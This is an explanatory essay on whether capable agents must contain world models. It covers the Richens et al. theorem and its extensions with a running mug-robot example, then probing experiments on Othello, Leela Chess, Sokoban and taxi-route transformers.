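A verifier needs a model of the problem to check a plan, and language models increasingly help write these models. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether they can turn a plain-language description into PDDL that a planner can run. Language models can also write the heuristics that guide a planner's search, and *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (2025) extends this to whole policies. The policies were faster on simple problems, but search guided by value functions written as programs solved harder ones.

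A description that runs can still be wrong. If the model leaves out the condition that the robot must be in the same room as the mug to grasp it, a planner will find a one-action plan, grasping the mug from the hall, and a verifier that uses the same description will accept it.

An agent that can act can test its program against what happens. *Tycho* (2026) describes an agent for the ARC-AGI-3 games that writes its world model as a program and replays all its past moves in it. If the program reproduces what the agent saw, the agent uses it to search for a winning sequence of moves. The agent stores the frame it expects after each move, and stops following the plan as soon as the real frame differs or the program changes. The paper notes that a successful replay doesn't establish that the program is right about moves the agent hasn't tried. For example, a mug robot's program could reproduce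 a hundred grasps of dry mugs and still be wrong about wet ones.

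## Whether capable agents must contain a world model

An agent that writes a program to simulate its world and replays its moves in that program clearly has a world model. Most trained policies have no part that a designer labeled a world model, and researchers disagree about whether such policies need one.

Rodney Brooks argued against internal models in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), calling the world its own best model. A robot that can look again at any moment has little need to store a description of what it would see. Brooks's robots connected sensors to motors through layers of simple behaviors, such as avoiding obstacles and wandering. A mug robot of this kind would roam the rooms, grasp anything mug-shaped in front of it, and follow the wall back to the hall.

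The opposite slogan is older and comes from the title of a 1970 paper by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. A regulator is anything that acts on a system to keep some outcome steady, as a thermostat does. The paper proves much less than its title suggests. Under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes the outcome as predictable as possible must respond to each state of the system with one fixed action. Conant and Ashby called this mapping from states to actions a model, even if every state maps to the same action. If a freezer's temperature is steadiest with the compressor always running, a switch stuck at "on" is a good regulator and therefore counts as a model of the freezer, although nobody could use it to predict the temperature.

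### A choice that reveals a probability

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved the stronger claim that an agent able to reach enough different goals must have learned its environment's transition probabilities. They assume that the environment has finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities, and that the agent sees the state and can get from any state to any other. The mug robot fails the last condition because it can't put the mug down, so we will now suppose it can return the mug to the kitchen counter.

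The agent is a policy that takes a goal as one of its inputs. Richens and colleagues build the goals in three stages:

1. A basic goal is a set of acceptable states or actions with a deadline, which is "now", "at the next step" or "eventually".
2. A sequential goal is a list of basic goals to meet in order. The length of the list is its depth.
3. A composite goal is an either-or choice between sequential goals.

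An agent counts as competent up to depth $n$ with failure rate $\delta$ if, for every composite goal of depth $n$ or less, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best achievable chance.

Some of these goals can be used to test what an agent predicts. Suppose the robot is in the hall and its gripper succeeds 80 percent of the time. Its goal is either to drive to the kitchen first and then have *at most* $k$ of its next 25 grasps succeed, or to drive to the office first and then have *more than* $k$ succeed. There is no time limit, so the detour through the office doesn't lower its chance of success. After the first move, the robot can only keep grasping the mug and putting it back, so that move shows which result it treats as more likely.

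| $k$ | Chance of at most $k$ successes | Chance of more than $k$ | Better first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 22% | 78% | office |
| 19 | 38% | 62% | office |
| 20 | 58% | 42% | kitchen |
| 21 | 77% | 23% | kitchen |

The best first move changes at $k = 20$, which gives the gripper's success rate, $20/25 = 0.8$. A program can find this switch by giving the policy the goal with different values of $k$ and reading only the first action each time, so the robot never has to carry out any grasps. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state gives the full table of transition probabilities.

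A less competent agent gives a less precise estimate. With $\delta = 0.1$, the robot can choose the worse option only if that option's chance of success is at least 90 percent of the better one's. None of the rows allows that, so the robot still switches at 20. With $\delta = 0.5$, it may switch at 19, 20 or 21, which gives estimates from 0.76 to 0.84.

In general, if $p$ is the true probability and $\hat p$ the estimate, the error satisfies

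$$|\hat p - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

Each attempt takes two subgoals, one for the grasp and one for its result, and the first move adds another, so a goal with 25 attempts has depth 51. For $n = 51$, $\delta = 0.1$ and $p = 0.5$, the bound is $\sqrt{0.5/45}$, or about 0.105.

The error bound shrinks as goals get longer, even for an agent that usually fails. With a failure rate of $\delta = 0.9$ on goals of depth 2,001, the error on a probability of 0.5 is still at most 0.05. For rare events, the error can be larger than the probability itself. At depth 51 and $\delta = 0.1$, the error for an outcome with probability 0.01 can reach 0.021, so the agent may act as though that outcome never happens.

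One objection is that these goals in effect test knowledge of probabilities, so naturally an agent needs that knowledge to achieve them. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, find this class of goals unnatural. Richens and colleagues give a more ordinary example, a maintenance robot that can either attempt a repair, in which every step has to work, or find an engineer. The robot also has to weigh the chance of a sequence of successes against an alternative. But few real tasks require at most 20 successes in 25 attempts, and the theorem gives no guarantee about an agent that is competent only at the tasks people usually set.

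### Agents with only immediate goals

The argument depends on goals with several steps. Suppose the robot is at the counter, can use either of two grips, and has to be holding the mug at the next step. The best choice depends only on which grip works more often, so the robot would choose the same grip whether the success rates were 0.8 and 0.6 or 0.3 and 0.1.

Richens and colleagues prove that even if an agent chooses optimally for every goal due at the next step, its choices cannot be used to bound any transition probability. If all actions have the same effect, every choice is optimal, so the agent's choices are consistent with any value of that probability from 0 to 1. Nayebi (2026) connects this to the weakness of the good regulator theorem in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, since a constant policy can be enough for immediate control but fails when a task takes several coordinated steps.

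### Testing the extraction

To test the procedure, Richens and colleagues generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action had at most five possible results. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 random steps, then used a simplified version of the algorithm to extract transition probabilities from the agents' choices. With goals of depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps to 0.034 for those trained on 10,000. Raising the depth to 600 lowered the error for the 10,000-step agents only to 0.031.

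The agents' limited data probably explain this floor. Ten thousand steps spread over 100 state-action pairs give about 100 observations of each pair. Estimating a probability of 0.2 by counting outcomes in 100 observations gives an average error of about 0.03. The procedure therefore seems to have recovered nearly everything the agents had learned.

The agents failed completely on some goals at every level of training, so the theorem guaranteed nothing for them. The extraction still worked because failure was low on average. But these agents planned with an explicit model learned from their data, so the experiment shows that the extraction procedure works on agents of that kind. It can't show that an agent trained without a model would develop one.

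The procedure can also recover false beliefs. Richens and colleagues point out that if an agent acts consistently with its own model, even an inaccurate one, the procedure returns that model within the same error bound.

### What it means for a policy to contain a model

The theorem is about the information a policy contains. A policy could in principle be a table that lists the right first action for every goal and history. A program could extract the transition probabilities from that table, although the table itself makes no predictions. Such a policy is a world model only together with the extraction program.

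Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove a model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. They still conclude that there is "no model-free path" to general agents. This is true in the sense that training, by whatever method, has to give the agent the information a world model contains, but it doesn't mean designers have to build a separate predictor. Brooks's position still holds for robots with a few fixed tasks, but not for an agent that has to handle every long either-or goal in its environment.

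The agent must also be competent on the transitions in question. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) shows that if an agent doesn't meet the required standard on the reachable goals, there is another environment where the same policy would also perform acceptably, so no one can tell from the policy which environment is the real one. The paper instead certifies individual transitions on which the agent is close to optimal, often bottlenecks that many tasks pass through. For example, the policy of a robot that is reliable only in the kitchen would show how often its grasps work, but little about the office.

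The theorem also assumes that the agent receives an explicit description of its task. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) considers agents that see only their own past observations and actions. These agents must work out which situation they are in, so any information about the environment has to be in their memory.

### Random policies and hidden states

The original proof covers only deterministic policies in fully observable environments. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both restrictions, but with a tradeoff.

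For policies that choose at random, the extraction works only if the failure rate is below one half. An agent that tosses a coin between the two options always gets at least half the best achievable chance of success, but its choices carry no information. Even below that limit, the error is larger: for 25 attempts, $\delta = 0.1$ and $p = 0.5$, the bound rises from 0.105 to about 0.19.

In the extension to hidden states, Cifuentes states the goals in terms of the true states, whether or not the agent can see them. Suppose the mug robot is blindfolded. After its first move, acting at random is optimal, because the goals have no time limit and the robot will eventually have tried to grasp the mug 25 times. The results count toward the goal even if the robot never learns them. Only the first move requires knowledge, so the robot must have the right probability but doesn't need to be able to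 track where it is.

Cifuentes calls this result somewhat counterintuitive and explains how it can fail. If the goals refer to observations and every state looks the same, an agent can be optimal without any knowledge of the environment. The result might also fail if the agent is penalized for taking too long.

Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough for deterministic policies. Each goal can be met by only two sequences, such as "seven successful grasps in a row" or "one failed grasp". With a success rate of 0.8, seven successes have a probability of $0.8^7 = 0.21$ and one failure has a probability of 0.2, so an optimal robot chooses the seven successes. Eight in a row have a probability of only 0.17, so it would then choose the failure. These two choices place the success rate between about 0.797 and 0.812. The error falls roughly in proportion to $\log n/n$ as $n$ grows,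 faster than the $1/\sqrt{n}$ of the original bound. This partly answers the complaint about unnatural goals, since many real plans depend on an action working several times in a row.

### What an agent has to remember

Nayebi deals with hidden states differently, by having the agent bet on what it will observe. The agent bets on whether a test, of the kind used in predictive state representations, will produce a particular result, and the test's actions are then carried out. Nayebi assumes only that the agent's regret, meaning the fraction of the best achievable success rate that it loses, is low on average over the bets.

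If the result has probability $p$, let $m = |p - \tfrac12|$ be its distance from a coin flip, and let $w$ be the probability that the agent makes the worse bet. The regret is then

$$w \cdot \frac{4m}{1+2m}.$$

An agent can therefore have low regret only if it rarely makes the worse bet on tests where one bet is much more likely to win than the other. Its behavior on those tests has to reflect correct predictions.

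The robot that starts in the hall with a 70 percent chance that the mug is in the kitchen shows why this requires memory. When it returns to the hall after searching the kitchen in vain, the hall looks the same, but the chance is now zero. Suppose that in each case the robot has to bet yes or no on "if I drive to the kitchen, I will see the mug". The right bet is yes before the search and no after it. A robot whose memory is the same in both cases has to bet the same way in both. If it always bets no, it has no regret after the search, but before the search it succeeds 30 percent of the time instead of 70, a regret of 0.57. Its average regret is 0.29, which is the lowest possible without memory. Any robot with a lower average on this pair must therefore remember something about the search.

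Earlier results showed that a belief state is enough for choosing well, and Nayebi's theorem shows that some of the distinctions in it are also necessary, namely those that reverse a confident bet. The agent doesn't have to store probabilities or distinguish histories that no bet in the evaluation separates. The evaluation also has to include enough bets where "yes" is right and enough where "no" is right. As with the good regulator theorem, the result could otherwise be satisfied trivially: if "no" were nearly always right, an agent that always bet no would have low regret and need no memory.

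A single bet shows only whether a probability is above or below one half, because a robot bets the same way at 70 percent as at 90. To recover the number, Nayebi has the agent choose between betting on the test and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, then varies that chance. With $K$ evenly spaced lotteries and an average regret of $\bar\delta$, the mean squared error is at most $2\bar\delta + 1/(4K^2)$. For ten lotteries, the root-mean-square error is therefore at most 0.05 with no regret and at most 0.15 with an average regret of 0.01.

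Nayebi also proves that an agent's inner state must distinguish between regimes when the right bet depends on the regime, and compares such variables to emotions. The proof doesn't support that comparison, since a mug robot that remembers whether it is lunchtime would also meet the requirement.

### Causes and counterfactuals

The recovered probabilities can be used to predict the effect of an intervention, such as having the robot grasp now. Nayebi shows that they generally can't be used to determine counterfactuals, meaning what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Suppose two grips each work half the time. In one environment, both would work on the same occasions, and in another, exactly one would work on each occasion. An agent that tries one grip at a time sees identical probabilities in both, so even perfect performance on the theorem's goals doesn't show which environment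 it is in. But after the first grip fails, the chance that the second would have worked on that occasion is 0 in the first environment and 1 in the second.

Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt (2024) had earlier proved a related theorem, in which the environment changes instead of the goal. An agent that adapts well to a large enough set of such changes must have learned a causal model. Adapting to these changes takes more knowledge than handling new goals. Suppose the kitchen light and a colleague's presence always change in the same step. Knowing this is enough for a robot to plan for any goal in the unchanged building. But if someone replaces the light switch with a timer, the robot has to know whether the colleague turns on the light or comes in because it is on. The transition probabilities are usually compatible with both explanations.

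### How much one optimal policy reveals

These theorems require competence at many goals. Harwood and colleagues ask how much an observer learns from a policy that is optimal for a single reward function. Suppose there are $n$ states and $m$ actions, and the observer begins with a uniform distribution over all possible transition probabilities. Learning the optimal policy then provides exactly

$$n \log_2 m \text{ bits}$$

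of information about the environment, for any reward that depends on the state and isn't the same everywhere.

In the proof, a policy assigns one of $m$ actions to each of $n$ states, so there are $m^n$ policies. Swapping the effects of actions turns an environment where one policy is best into an equally likely environment where another is best, so each policy is optimal in the same share of environments. Because ties have probability zero, that share is $1/m^n$, and learning which policy is optimal narrows the possible environments by a factor of $m^n$.

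For an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the result implies that an optimal policy provides about 46 bits of information about the environment. A complete model needs 1,900 independent probabilities, so the policy provides about a fortieth of a bit for each. Writing down such a policy also takes about 46 bits, so all the information in it is evidence about the environment. Still, being perfect at one task requires very little of a world model. The result assumes a deterministic policy without memory that sees the full state, and it doesn't cover policies that are only nearly optimal.

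### Looking inside trained networks

The theorems use only an agent's choices, but researchers with access to a network's internal activations can look for a model directly. They train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts a fact about the world from the activations. Accurate predictions don't establish that the network relies on a world model, because the probe may compute part of the answer itself, and the network may not use the information. Researchers therefore also change the activations and check whether the network's output changes accordingly.

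Kenneth Li, Aspen Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on 20 million randomly generated games of Othello, a board game in which players flip each other's discs. The network received only lists of moves, without the board or the rules, and learned to predict legal next moves. A probe with one hidden layer, trained on the network's activations, classified each square as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7 percent. On an untrained network, such probes got about a quarter of the squares wrong. The researchers then edited the activations until the probe's output showed a changed disc. In 1,000 tests, the network's predictions differed from the legal moves on the changed board by 0.12 moves on average, compared with 2.68 without the edit. Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg (2023) found that even a linear probe works if it classifies discs as "mine" and "yours"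 instead of black and white.

This is strong evidence that the network represents the state of the board and uses that representation. The network must also compute how each move changes the board, but the experiments didn't test whether it predicts the results of moves not yet played. They offer no evidence of planning, since the network learned to make legal moves rather than good ones.

Erik Jenner, Shreyas Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for planning in Leela Chess Zero's policy network, which they ran without tree search. They selected about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. For each puzzle, they ran the network on a slightly altered position and copied the activations for single squares into its run on the original position. Leela's choice of first move often depended heavily on the activations for the square where its next move would end, after the opponent's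 reply. A probe could predict that later move with 92 percent accuracy. They also found attention heads, the parts of a transformer that pass information between positions, that carried information from the squares of later moves to those of earlier ones.

Leela's network represents a future move as well as the present board, and uses that move to choose the current one. This is evidence of lookahead along one line of play in tactical positions. Jenner and colleagues didn't show that Leela compares several lines, as a tree search does.

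Thomas Bush, Stephen Chung and colleagues (2025) found something closer to planning in an agent that played Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets and one wrong push can leave the player permanently stuck. The agent was a recurrent network trained by model-free reinforcement learning, and it performed three rounds of internal computation per move. The researchers used linear probes to read from its memory, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next enter the square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Together these directions formed a route for the agent and the boxes. When the researchers wrote a different, longer route into the memory, the agent usually followed it. The routes became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait before its first move.

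The agent thus forms a plan, improves it with more computation and acts on it, although nobody gave it a model or a search procedure. The probes identify predicted effects of its future actions, which are part of a dynamics model, but they don't isolate a component that could predict the result of any action in any position.

Richens and colleagues say that such intervention experiments may be circular, because expecting an agent to respond consistently to changes in its representations comes close to assuming a causal model. This objection is weaker here, since the researchers measured whether the networks responded consistently rather than assuming it.

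### Good predictions from an incoherent map

Keyon Vafa, Justin Chen and colleagues (2024) showed that accurate predictions can be misleading evidence of a world model. They trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi trips in New York. A model trained on shortest routes almost always proposed legal turns and found valid routes. The researchers then tested whether it treated two routes to the same intersection as equivalent and distinguished routes that ended in different places. It often failed both tests. The street map they reconstructed from its directions included streets with impossible orientations and connections that passed over other streets.

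Forcing detours by replacing about 1 percent of the model's turns with other legal ones cut the share of valid routes from nearly 100 percent to about two-thirds. A model trained on random walks held up much better, presumably because its data included many more ways to reach each intersection. The first model therefore had neither a consistent state nor reliable dynamics, despite its nearly perfect predictions.

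This result is consistent with the theorems. Proposing a legal next turn is an immediate goal, and agents with only immediate goals need no world model. The model failed at the more demanding task of finding a route after an arbitrary detour. The Othello network may represent the board coherently because it was trained on random games. When Vafa and colleagues applied their tests to Othello, a model trained on random games did well, while one trained on championship games did badly.

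In 2025, Vafa, Peter Chang and colleagues tested whether a network that predicts orbits has learned the law behind them. They trained a transformer on simulated solar systems until it predicted the planets' positions accurately, then trained it a little further to output the force on a planet. The forces didn't follow Newton's law of gravitation, and the formulas that best fitted them differed from one sample of solar systems to the next. The network had learned to predict trajectories without learning a general rule that carried over to a closely related question. This test measures what a network readily generalizes from a few examples, so its activations may still encode the force in some usable form. But an agent with a new goal depends on that kind of generalization, which accurate prediction of familiar trajectories didn't provide here.
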